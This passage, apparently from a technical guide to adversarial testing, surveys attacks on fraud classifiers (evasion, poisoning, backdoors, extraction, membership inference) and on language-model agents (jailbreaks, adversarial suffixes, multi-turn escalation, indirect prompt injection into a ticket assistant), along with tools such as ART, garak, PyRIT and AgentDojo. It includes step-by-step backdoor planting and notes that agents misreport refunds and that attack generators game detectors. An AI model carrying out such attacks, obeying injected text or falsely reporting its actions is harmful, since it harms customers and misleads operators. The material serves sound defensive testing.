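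SecML plots how a model's accuracy falls as the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed, rises. In *secml*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) call this plot a security evaluation curve. They also demonstrated attacks meant to make a neural network label a photograph of a race car as a tiger. They set the Carlini and Wagner attack to favour a confident mistake over a small change, and the resulting change had a Euclidean size of 1.87. PGD succeeded with the same budget, as did a version of PGD that could alter only the pixels of the license plate, but by any amount. One photograph is little evidence of how robust the network is, but the license plate attack shows that an attacker can also be limited by which pixels they may change.

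### Searching without gradients

A dishonest merchant who sees only scores can use them to estimate the gradients. In the example, setting x₁ to 0.61 gives a score of 0.42, and setting it to 0.59 gives 0.38. The slope is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.02 = 2, which is the weight on x₁. This takes two queries per feature, or six for this model. Estimating a single gradient for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 300,000 queries.

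ART's score-based attacks reduce the number of queries needed. The zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) attack estimates the slope for a few features at a time. Square changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction.

The thief sees only whether an order goes through, and so needs a decision-based attack. HopSkipJump begins with an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, however different it is from the original. It then repeats three steps:

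1. Find the boundary on the line between the two inputs by repeatedly halving the distance.
2. Make many small random changes at that point and see which ones keep the wanted answer. Their average shows roughly which direction leads away from the boundary.
3. Move a short way in that direction, then search back towards the original.

Each round should end with an input closer to the original. The thief who found the $175 limit in eight orders was applying step 1 to a single feature.

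Models built from decision trees, which are common in fraud detection, may need a black-box attack even when the team has white-box access. A tree's score stays flat as a feature changes and then jumps at a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. ART has an attack that uses the thresholds of a single tree to find a nearby branch with a different prediction. HopSkipJump is easier to use against hundreds of trees combined because it requires only their final decision.

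SecML defines the attacker's goal and limits separately from the search method, so a tester can switch from a white-box to a black-box attack by replacing the gradient-based solver. Melis and colleagues also designed the library to count model and gradient evaluations, which shows whether an attack would have stayed within the query budget.

### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can also train a substitute model and use its gradients. This can work even if the substitute is a poor copy. In the example, the gradient-sign attack uses only the signs of the weights, so a substitute with weights of 1, −3 and 0.1 produces the same altered input as the real model.

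If the substitute has the wrong sign on the third weight, the attacker raises x₃ instead of lowering it. The score then falls by only 0.375, to 0.025, and the real model still flags the input. A slightly larger budget would make up for the mistake.

Nicolae and colleagues note that researchers have shown that attacks transfer between a variety of model architectures, "in the image classification domain, at least". The payment company should test whether attacks transfer on its own data before concluding how much a thief could learn from a substitute model.

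### Features that an attacker can't change freely

The attacks described so far assume that every feature can change slightly in either direction. This is reasonable for pixels but produces nonsensical payment records.

The team might run the gradient-sign attack on the thief's $400 order without limits on the features. The order scores 3.9 and must drop by 0.9 to get through. The weights add up to 0.004 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.304, so the attack lowers every feature by 0.9/2.304, or about 0.39. This gives an order for $399.61 from an account that is 61% new, with addresses that are 61% different. It scores 3, the classifier lets it through, and the library reports a success. But nobody can place such an order, because the last two features can only be yes or no. With those two back at their real values, the order scores 3.9 again and the company blocks it.

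Attacks on malware classifiers face stricter limits because the altered file still has to run. Changing a byte in the middle of a program may break it, but adding bytes that the program never uses will not. In network data, features often depend on each other. For example, a connection's total size is the number of packets multiplied by their average size, so changing only one of these numbers produces a record of traffic that cannot exist.

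Libraries offer several partial solutions:

- SecML lets the tester set upper and lower limits for each feature, as in the license plate attack. Several ART attacks, including PGD and HopSkipJump, accept a mask that marks which features may change.
- ART's LowProFool is an attack for tables of data. It avoids changing the features that a human reviewer would consider most important, but the tester still has to rule out impossible values.
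- ART's Malware Gradient Descent confines its changes to parts of a file where they won't affect the program, such as padding at the end.
- TextAttack builds an attack from a goal, a way of changing the text, a search method and a set of constraints. It might replace "free" with "complimentary" in a spam message, then reject the new version if the part of speech or the meaning has changed too much.

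The team usually has to write code to enforce a rule that links features. For network data, the target connection can recalculate the total size after every change, or reject inputs with inconsistent numbers.

Even with the right limits, these attacks would miss the thief's method, because they alter one input at a time and the thief replaces one order with three. In a few lines of code, the team can write a search that divides $400 into equal orders and increases the number of orders until the classifier approves them. Two orders of $200 still score 3.1 each, so the search would stop at three.

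### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attacker's problem has one optimisation inside another:

choose poison P to maximise harm(θ), where θ = train(D + P)

D is the clean training data and θ is the set of parameters that training produces. Trying every possible P would require retraining the model for each one. ART and SecML both include attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. These attacks avoid the repeated retraining by estimating how one extra training point would shift the finished model. The attacker needs the training data, a separate validation set and white-box access. Success is measured by how much errors on clean data increase.

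A backdoor is simpler to plant. If the payment company retrains on merchants' reports and has replaced its formula with a larger model that also reads product codes, a dishonest merchant could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a rare product code, and the answer it should produce, which is "genuine".
2. Place orders that look fraudulent and carry the code.
3. Report the blocked orders as genuine, so that they enter the training data with the wrong label.
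4. Wait for the company to retrain the model, then add the code to fraudulent orders.

To carry out a backdoor attack, an attacker needs to influence some training examples and their labels, but doesn't need to see the model. The basic backdoor attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) takes a function that adds the trigger and returns altered examples with new labels. A team checking its own model can then train a copy on these examples and test it.

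The test needs two measurements. The first is the backdoor success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that get the answer the attacker wants. If the model approves 90 of 100 fraudulent orders with the code and 4 of the same 100 without it, the backdoor clearly works. The second is accuracy on ordinary orders. This may hardly change, so a company that monitors only accuracy can miss the backdoor.

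Some attackers can add examples but not choose their labels. ART's clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on examples that already belong to the target class. It also distorts those examples, which encourages the model to rely on the trigger. The attacker needs a proxy model with gradients to compute the distortion. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists a default of poisoning a third of the target class, which is probably far more than an outsider could manage at the payment company.

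Six of ART's 11 poisoning attacks require a neural network, and two others target models that generate data. The team could not use any of those eight on the original fraud formula.

### Extraction

The extraction attack Copycat CNN works like surrogate training. It sends unlabeled inputs to the target and trains a new model on the target's predictions. The tester then compares the copy with the target on inputs new to both models.

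A model extraction attack needs only black-box access to the target and produces a working classifier that copies it. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the tester sets the number of queries, which defaults to one according to the *art.attacks.extraction* page. A tester who keeps the default will get a useless copy and may wrongly conclude that the target is hard to steal.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe three common measures of success:

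- Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly.
- Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.
- Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made for the copy that also fool the target.

Suppose a target classifies 90 of 100 orders correctly, and a copy agrees with it on 87 of those and repeats eight of its ten mistakes. The copy's fidelity is 95%, because it matches the target on 95 orders. Its accuracy is 89%, because there are only two possible answers, so it is right on the two orders where it doesn't repeat the target's mistake. A rival who wants to sell a competing service needs accuracy, while a thief planning an evasion attack benefits more from fidelity because the target's mistakes are useful to them.

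ART has two other extraction attacks. Knockoff Nets can choose its queries according to how useful earlier answers were. Functionally Equivalent Extraction tries to recover the parameters themselves, but works only on a small neural network with two layers. Each unit in the first layer outputs zero up to a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line, so the network's output bends wherever a unit switches on. The attack finds these bends and calculates the weights from the changes in slope. It needs raw scores, because a label such as "approved" or "blocked" doesn't reveal a slope.

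Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that introduced extraction attacks, which steal a model's behaviour, and 47 of them targeted image classifiers. They considered the work in other areas too scattered to support general conclusions about evaluation.

### Membership inference

The aim of membership inference is to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attack depends on overfitting, which means that the model has partly memorised its training records and handles them differently from new ones. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* page describes a version that learns to recognise the difference:

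1. Gather some records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not.
2. Record the target's prediction for each.
3. Train a second model to tell the two groups apart from those predictions.
4. Give the second model the target's prediction for a new record. It returns 1 for a member of the training data and 0 for a non-member.

A company testing its own model has the records for step 1. Outsiders usually lack them, but they can train shadow models, which imitate the target, on data they control. ART trains three shadow models by default. It can also generate records for them, but by default it fills every column with a random number between 0 and 1. According to the documentation, this is wrong for categories stored as a group of columns in which exactly one holds a 1. If blood type is stored this way, for example, a generated patient record could contain fractions of several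 types.

ART also has a much cruder attack, which labels a record a member of the training set if the model classifies it correctly. If a model is right on all its training records and on 80% of new ones, this rule identifies every member but also mislabels 80% of non-members. In a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complicated attack should at least beat 60% on the same test.

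Precision, the share of records identified as members that really were, matters most to someone who wants to know whether one neighbour was a patient at an HIV clinic. The crude rule's precision is only 100/180, about 56%. Recall, the share of all members that the attack finds, matters more for estimating how many patients are exposed.

Hiding the model's confidence doesn't necessarily stop membership inference. ART's label-only version uses HopSkipJump to measure how far a record is from the decision boundary and treats a large distance as a sign of membership, which can take many queries. Peng, Roh and colleagues report in *OSLO* that the best earlier label-only attacks needed 6,000 queries, and that theirs achieves higher precision with one. In *LoMime* (2026), the attacker first extracts a substitute model, then runs membership inference on it without sending the target further queries.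 A team that has dismissed extraction as harmless may therefore need to reconsider if its training data is private.

Among ART's other inference attacks, attribute inference uses the target model to guess a missing detail about a person, such as their income. ART's *attribute inference* page includes baselines that guess from the person's other details without using the target. If a baseline does just as well, access to the target hasn't helped the attacker. Model inversion tries to reconstruct a typical input for a class, such as a face. Database reconstruction recovers one missing training record, but the attacker must already have all the others. Few outsiders will have them, but the attack can still be useful as a worst-case test.

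### How many attacks ART contains

Published counts of the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) vary widely. One copy of its site advertises 39 attack modules, Catal and Günther counted 60 in 2024, and a 2026 review by AppSecSanta, a site that compares security tools, gives more than 55.

The current documentation supports a higher figure of 70 attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox index lists 56 evasion entries, or 47 after merging versions of the same attack for different frameworks. There are also 11 poisoning attacks, three extraction attacks and nine inference attacks, not counting the baselines, the tool for training shadow models and a second name for the crude membership-inference rule. Counting every entry separately gives 83.

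Neither number matches the software exactly. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0* records two new evasion attacks that the index doesn't list. According to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, the next version dropped support for MXNet and an old version of TensorFlow, along with attacks that worked only in them. The index still lists both frameworks.

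A more accurate count wouldn't help the payment company much. Many of the attacks are close variants of one another, and AutoAttack mostly runs other attacks on the list. Adversarial patches, laser beams and distorted speech add to the total but are useless against a payment order, and none of the 70 attacks would split the thief's order into three.

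## Attacks on language models and agents

Testing the fraud classifier involves changing a few numbers and comparing the resulting score with a cut-off. An attack on the ticket assistant changes words instead, and there are far more possible tickets than anyone could try. Libraries for language models therefore collect prompts that have worked before, ways of rewriting them, and procedures for finding new ones. garak runs a long list of tests, while PyRIT mainly provides components from which a tester builds an attack.

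### A garak test from prompt to report

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled the tool on Nmap, a program that sends packets to machines on a network and analyses what comes back. garak sends prompts instead. It has five main parts:

- The generator is the target connection. It can be anything that returns text for a given input, including a commercial model, a web address or a Python function. The name is confusing, because the generator produces the target's replies and not the attacks.
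- A probe holds or creates the prompts for one kind of weakness.
- A buff alters a probe's prompts before they go out, for example by paraphrasing them or putting them in lower case.
- A detector examines the replies for signs of one kind of failure.
- The harness decides which probes to run and passes the replies to the right detectors.

The assistant's team might start with one of the "do anything now" probes, or DAN for short. These contain prompts that early chatbot users passed around, which ask the model to play a character with no rules. The test runs as follows:

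1. garak reads the type and name of the model from the command line, selects the probe and its detector, and starts the generator.
2. The probe puts the prompt into an object that garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls an attempt, and passes it to the generator.
3. The generator sends the prompt to the model ten times, adds the ten replies to the attempt, and hands it back.
4. The detector searches each reply for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken".
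5. The evaluator counts the results. If three of the ten replies contain such a phrase, the attack success rate is 30%.
6. garak writes a full log of prompts, replies and detector results, a shorter "hitlog" of the failures, and a web page that summarises the run.

Ten replies are too few to reliably tell a 30% rate from a 50% rate. garak has an option to estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and measuring how much the rate varies.

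Searching for phrases is quick, but it catches only failures that someone anticipated. One of garak's other detectors checks whether the software packages that a model recommends exist, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it. Others use trained classifiers, for example to recognise toxic language.

Running the scan takes little expertise. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is a tutorial for developers who don't yet know what jailbreaking means. Interpreting the results is harder. A successful DAN prompt shows that a user can get the model to break its developer's rules, but it doesn't show that a ticket can trigger a refund. The team would learn more from garak's probes for prompt injection, for sending a conversation to an outside server, and for invisible characters, which a model may read even though a person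 checking the ticket can't see them. These probes still examine only the text the model returns, so the team would need its own detector to find out whether a refund was issued.

### Building a PyRIT test for the assistant

Microsoft designed PyRIT so that testers can swap its parts. Datasets supply objectives, prompts and templates. Converters rewrite a prompt, and testers can apply several in a row. Targets receive the final prompt, and scorers rate the response with a yes or no, a category or a point on a scale. The attack connects these parts and determines the next step, and a database called the memory stores every message and score.

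A PyRIT target does not have to be a model. Microsoft gives the example of an indirect injection test in which one target is a storage account and a later target reads from it. The ticket team can put its ticket form in place of the storage account:

1. The dataset supplies the objective, a $40 refund for a customer who has bought nothing.
2. A second language model, the attacking model, writes a ticket intended to achieve it.
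3. If customers can attach files, a converter puts the text into a Word document.
4. The first target files the ticket.
5. The second target starts the assistant, waits for it to finish, and collects the reply, the outgoing messages and the refund log.
6. The scorer looks for the refund in the log. If there is none, the attacking model reads the assistant's reply and writes another ticket, until a refund appears or the query budget runs out.
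7. The team takes the successful ticket, the number of attempts and the log entry from the memory and puts them in its report.

PyRIT provides the loop, the converters and the memory, but the team has to write both targets and the scorer. The team should also protect the memory, because Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* points out that this database holds harmful prompts and responses and possibly leaked data.

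PyRIT has ready-made scenarios for teams that want something closer to garak. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, each scenario packages attacks, datasets and scoring, and a tester can run one with a single command. One family of scenarios is named after garak and covers its encoding tests. Microsoft also sells access to PyRIT's attacks through its cloud platform, Foundry. When Microsoft (2025) extended that service from models to agents, it advertised more than 20 attack strategies.

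Promptfoo takes a third approach. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how a tester lists the target and the tests in a configuration file, plugins generate the attacks, and an automated grader then judges the replies. A team can keep this file with the application's code. Anyone who changes the assistant's instructions can then rerun the same tests, and the file's history shows whether anyone has removed a test.

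### Fixed prompts, encodings and paraphrases

The simplest attack reuses a prompt that has worked before. It takes little effort, and because every model gets the same words, the results are easy to compare. But a developer can train a model to refuse those words without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2023 explanation by Wei and colleagues of why safety training fails. One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a role-play prompt puts these aims in conflict. The other cause is mismatched generalisation. General training teaches a model to read many languages and codes, but safety training uses mostly ordinary English, so the model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

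Attackers can exploit that second gap by encoding their prompts. Base64, for example, turns text into a string of letters and digits that many models can decode. Encoding can also weaken an attack, because the model may misread the text or treat it as suspicious. When Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Base64 prompts succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 80% for unaltered prompts.

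Paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, is probably the greater danger for the ticket assistant. The company could reject tickets containing long strings of code, since few honest customers send them, but a reworded instruction looks like any other complaint.

Combining prompts, converters and repeated attempts quickly uses up a query budget. With 20 prompts, five converters and ten attempts at each combination, a team makes 1,000 calls. If it applies the converters in pairs and the order matters, there are 20 possible pairs, and the total rises to 4,000.

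### Suffixes found with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can search for text in much the same way as for a change to an image. The attacker adds a suffix to a request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The quantity to minimise is

L(s) = −log p(t | r + s)

where r is the request, s is the suffix, t is the opening that the attacker wants, and p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. If a suffix raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. A model that has begun by agreeing will often carry on and answer the request.

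Words can't be adjusted gradually, as pixel brightness can, so the attack uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements at each position in the suffix would lower the loss. It then tries a sample of them on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats.

The finished suffix often looks like gibberish, which a filter can detect. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a limit on perplexity in its version of the problem. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so the limit forces the search towards more natural wording.

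The ticket team can't calculate gradients for a model it rents. It can search for a suffix on an open model instead, then try it on the assistant, since suffixes sometimes transfer between model families. garak includes suffixes from earlier searches and can also run new searches.

### Search by an attacking model

A language model can search for attack prompts without gradients. In PAIR, an attacking model reads the target's reply, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. PAIR follows a single line of attempts, so a bad early idea can waste the whole budget.

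Tree of attacks with pruning, or TAP, follows several lines at once:

1. The attacking model writes several variations of the current prompt.
2. An evaluating model discards those that have drifted away from the objective.
3. The target answers the rest.
4. The evaluating model scores the answers, and the attack keeps the most promising prompts for the next round.

Suppose the attack keeps three prompts after each round and writes four variations of each. The first round starts from one prompt, so it needs at most four calls to the target. Each later round needs at most 12, for a total of at most 52 calls over five rounds. The pruning in step 2 reduces the number of calls because the attack doesn't send the discarded prompts to the target.

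The search needs a score that measures partial progress. If the score records only whether the assistant paid a refund, every failed ticket gets the same score. The team could give one point when the assistant looks up the order, two when it prepares a refund, and three when it pays. An outsider can't see the first two stages and would need more attempts to find a ticket that triggers the refund, but the same ticket would work just as well for them.

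### Gradual escalation over several messages

Some attacks are spread over several messages, none of which looks like an attack by itself. Crescendo, which PyRIT includes, begins with an innocent question related to the attacker's objective. Each later message asks for a little more and builds on the model's previous answers. The method exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far.

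The ticket assistant remembers nothing between tickets except its notes on each customer. An attacker could ask about the refund policy in one ticket, mention a delivery problem in a second so that the assistant records it, and cite that record in a third as grounds for a refund. A scan that sends only one ticket per invented customer would miss this attack.

To test for it, the team has to file the tickets in order under one customer, let the notes build up, and then restore the original notes before the next attempt. Otherwise a success may be due to something an earlier attempt left behind.

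### Indirect injection through documents and tool results

These methods all deal with the wording of an attack, while indirect injection is about how the attack reaches the model. The ticket team has ruled out jailbreaks aimed at forbidden text, but it can still use the search methods developed for them to look for attacks that obtain a refund or reveal a customer's address.

The assistant might read an attacker's text in the ticket, in an attachment, in the name on the customer's account, or in the result of a tool that fetches a parcel's delivery status from another company. The model may be more likely to act on the text if it comes from a tool that the operator provided than if it comes from a stranger's ticket.

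A test should therefore vary where the injection is placed as well as how it is worded. Five injections in each of four places make 20 combinations, and 59 attempts at each require 1,180 runs. Injections that real attackers have used are good choices for some of the five. Each run also needs an ordinary task that leads the assistant to the planted text, because an injection in the delivery status has no effect if the assistant never checks the delivery.

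### Checking what the assistant did

Suppose the team files 100 malicious tickets and uses a detector that reads only the assistant's replies. The detector flags 12 replies in which the assistant says it has issued a refund. The refund log shows nine payments, only five of them for flagged tickets, so the detector produced seven false positives and missed four actual refunds.

A language model can write that it has issued a refund when it never called the refund tool. It can also call the tool and then reply only about delivery times, perhaps because the injected text included an instruction not to mention the money.

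The log alone isn't enough either, because it won't show that the assistant revealed another customer's address in its reply. If the assistant requests a refund above the tool's $50 limit, no money moves, but the attacker has still taken control of the model and could request a smaller refund next time. The team should save the text, every tool call with its details, and the state of the records afterwards.

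### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo is a test environment for this problem. The version that Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task, presumably for a later version.

The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service, and the workplace chat program Slack. In one example, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. The tester places an injection at a marked spot in one of the environment's realistic emails, then lets the agent work on the user's request. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts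 to see what the agent sent and where, so no language model has to judge whether the attack worked.

AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, it may have resisted the injection only because it could not do the task. The ticket team needs the same check, because an injection asking for a $500 refund would never lead to a payment, even if the model followed it.

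Testers usually also measure whether the agent completed the user's task. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model in front of an agent's tools and reports both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed. If only attack success were measured, a guard that blocked every tool call would look perfect.

The ticket team can copy this design, but it can't infer much about its own assistant from AgentDojo's results for an email or banking agent. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledged that their first attacks were relatively simple. A newer environment, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes outside instructions that the agent should follow. This is realistic for a help desk, where the assistant's job includes handling instructions from strangers, such as a ticket asking the company to use a new delivery address.

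### Reasoning models in a 2025 garak study

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. These steps might help a model notice a trick, or they might give the attacker more to manipulate. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak to compare three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama). They ran 35 probe variants in seven categories and sampled each probe three times per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied.

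| Category | Probe variants | Success against non-reasoning models | Success against reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| DAN role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Web page scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

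Overall, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. This small advantage depends on how the categories are weighted. DAN prompts account for almost half of the probes, while two of the categories have only one probe each. If all seven categories count equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, with a success rate for attacks of 45.1%, compared with 44.4% for the others.

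The differences between categories are larger but not consistent across families. The tree attack succeeded against DeepSeek's reasoning model 81.5% of the time and against its non-reasoning model 3.7%. With Llama, it succeeded less often against the reasoning model (25.9%) than against the non-reasoning one (48.1%). All the rates for this probe are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that every model faced the same 27 attempts. Krishna and colleagues may have replayed prompts from an earlier search. If so, the figures don't show how often a new search against each model would have succeeded.

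The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning. For example, the non-reasoning Llama model is Meta's and has 70 billion parameters, while the reasoning version is NVIDIA's and has 49 billion. The non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in code. These differences, or separate safety training, may explain some of the gaps.

All six models date from September 2024 to March 2025, and newer ones have superseded them, so these rates are a poor guide for a team choosing a model now. The study still shows that an average over garak's probes depends heavily on how many variants of each attack the library contains.

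### OpenRT

OpenRT, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026, brings 37 published attack methods into one framework. They include gradient searches, encodings, multi-turn conversations, attacks through images, and attacks by several models working together. A tester can change the target, dataset, attack or judge separately, and the software runs many attacks at once.

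In the developers' own comparison, the next largest frameworks had 19 methods and PyRIT had nine. Wang and colleagues counted only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treated variants of a method as one, so their totals are lower than the ones projects advertise.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attacks against 20 models and reported an average success rate of 49.14%. Averages for individual models ranged from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures show that the attacks work, but not whether they improve on older libraries, because the team did not report results for an older library on the same models.

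The most useful result for testers is that success rates varied widely between attacks. RedQueen, a multi-turn attack, succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast only 1.5% of the time, while X-Teaming, in which several attacking models plan the conversation together, succeeded 90.5% of the time. A tester who had tried only RedQueen would have thought the model very secure.

### Trained attack generators

A library can include a model trained to write attacks, rather than storing the attacks themselves. Since its early days, garak has included a simple version that its developers trained on conversations that had led other models to fail. In April 2026, NVIDIA researchers described a more general method that generates attacks from a goal stated in plain language.

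In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks. For each goal, a larger model suggested specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme. Qwen3-8B wrote an attack, the target replied, and a judge applied the marking scheme. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 for output from which the software could not extract an attack. Training then adjusted Qwen3-8B to increase its reward.

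The researchers measured the gain themselves, by comparing the trained attacker with the untrained Qwen3-8B:

| Goals | Untrained | Trained | Who or what judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.89% | 85% | A language model with the marking schemes |
| Held out of training | 20.87% | 29.35% | garak's detectors |

The second row matters more to a team with its own goal, and the gain there is about 8 percentage points instead of 51. Another version of the trained attacker reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but it had not performed best in validation, so a team would have had no reason to choose it in advance.

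Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attackers against two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b-it. The successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. In earlier experiments, they rewarded an attacker directly for triggering a single garak detector, and it tended to produce simpler attacks and more often found ways to trigger the detector without achieving the goal. The ticket team would run the same risk if it rewarded an attacker for making the assistant write "refund issued".

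### Agents that choose the attacks

Choosing among the many available attacks and converters takes considerable work, so the security vendor Dreadnode gives the task to an AI agent. The tester describes the objective in ordinary language, and the agent picks attacks, converters and scorers from a library, writes and runs a Python script, and summarises the results. The tester can then ask for a different method without setting everything up again. Dreadnode's catalogue contains more than 45 attacks, 450 converters (which it calls transforms) and 130 scorers.

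In May 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues, all at Dreadnode, reported a trial against Llama 4 Scout. They gave the agent 68 harmful goals and wrote no code. It ran 674 attacks using TAP, Crescendo and a related method called Graph of Attacks, and sent 7,727 prompts in about three hours. TAP needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, against 9.4 for Crescendo.

They say that this reduces weeks of work to hours, but they timed only the agent, not a person doing the same job by hand. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. They cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, of 1,674 people attempting 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. That is some evidence for automation, although the people who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled.

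The headline success rate of about 85% is generous. It matches the 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 cases of partial compliance. At least 152 findings must therefore have been refusals, which is also the number of findings the software rated as low severity. The success rate for full jailbreaks alone is 59.5%.

Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their software lets a person correct a judgment and recalculates the totals. The trial tested only the target model's written replies, although the catalogue includes attacks on tools. The ticket team could let such an agent choose and run its attacks, but would still have to connect it to the ticket form and the refund log.

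## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

Suppose the payment company replaces its three-part formula with a neural network, runs a dozen of ART's attacks against it, and gets a success rate of zero. The network may be robust, or the attacks may be weak. Papernot and colleagues built CleverHans with this ambiguity in mind. Tests of language models can also err in the opposite direction. A detector may count a harmless reply as a success, and the ticket team then looks for a weakness that its assistant doesn't have.

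Papernot and colleagues asked researchers to report the library version, the attacks and the settings with every result. Their sample report gives an accuracy of 97.9% on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3. Another researcher could repeat that test but would learn little about the model, because the attack takes only one step. To interpret a failed attack, a tester has to know how well the attack finds weaknesses that exist.

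### How AttackBench scores an attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured this for gradient-based evasion attacks. It collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and from the original researchers' code where available.

The team tested nine neural networks that classify images, two of them undefended. Five were for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and four were for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The team used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images, and left out some implementations on ImageNet that had done badly on CIFAR-10. It reported 815 experiments in total, but its counts for the two datasets add up to 650.

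Attacks differ in how much computation they use. A step usually takes one forward pass, in which the network calculates its output, and one backward pass, in which the software calculates the gradient. Some attacks also restart several times or tune their own settings, so a limit on steps would favour them. Cinà and colleagues instead allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps.

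A wrapper around the network counted the passes and enforced the limit, so no attack had to be rewritten. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack could keep running but got no more useful information. The wrapper also saved the best result from the run, because some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

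Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest successful change, so AttackBench runs them at different budgets to search for it. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then narrows the gap between them. The search uses ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

The score, called optimality, compares each attack with an imaginary best attack. For every image, the best attack gets the smallest successful change that any of the tested implementations found. Let ρₐ(ε) be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when attack a may make changes of size ε. The area under that curve is

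Aₐ = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

where ε₀ is the size at which the best attack has fooled the network on every image. A strong attack brings accuracy down quickly and leaves a small area. If ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images and A* is the best attack's area, the optimality of attack a is

ξₐ = (ρε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its optimality is 0. An attack that matches the best one on every image has an optimality of 1.

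Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. Each image counts as correct until ε reaches the change that fools the network, so the best attack's area is the average of the four changes, 2.5. A weaker attack needs changes of 2, 3, 4 and 6. The last one counts as 4, because the curve stops at ε₀, so the area is 3.25. The weaker attack's optimality is (4 − 3.25)/(4 − 2.5), or 50%. With no limit on the size of the change, its success rate would still be 100%.

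Cinà and colleagues averaged these scores over the networks for each dataset. Among attacks that try to change as few pixels as possible, σ-zero did best, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Among attacks that try to keep the largest change to any pixel small, a version of Auto-PGD (APGD), the form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did best on both datasets, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The single-step gradient-sign attack, which limits the same kind of change, scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10.

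No attack reached 100%, so a tester who runs several good attacks and keeps the best result for each image will find more than any single attack would. Even the combined result may miss a smaller change that fools the model.

### The same attack in two libraries

Some of the largest differences were between copies of the same attack, such as the version of APGD that measures the change to an image by adding up the changes to its pixels (the ℓ1 norm).

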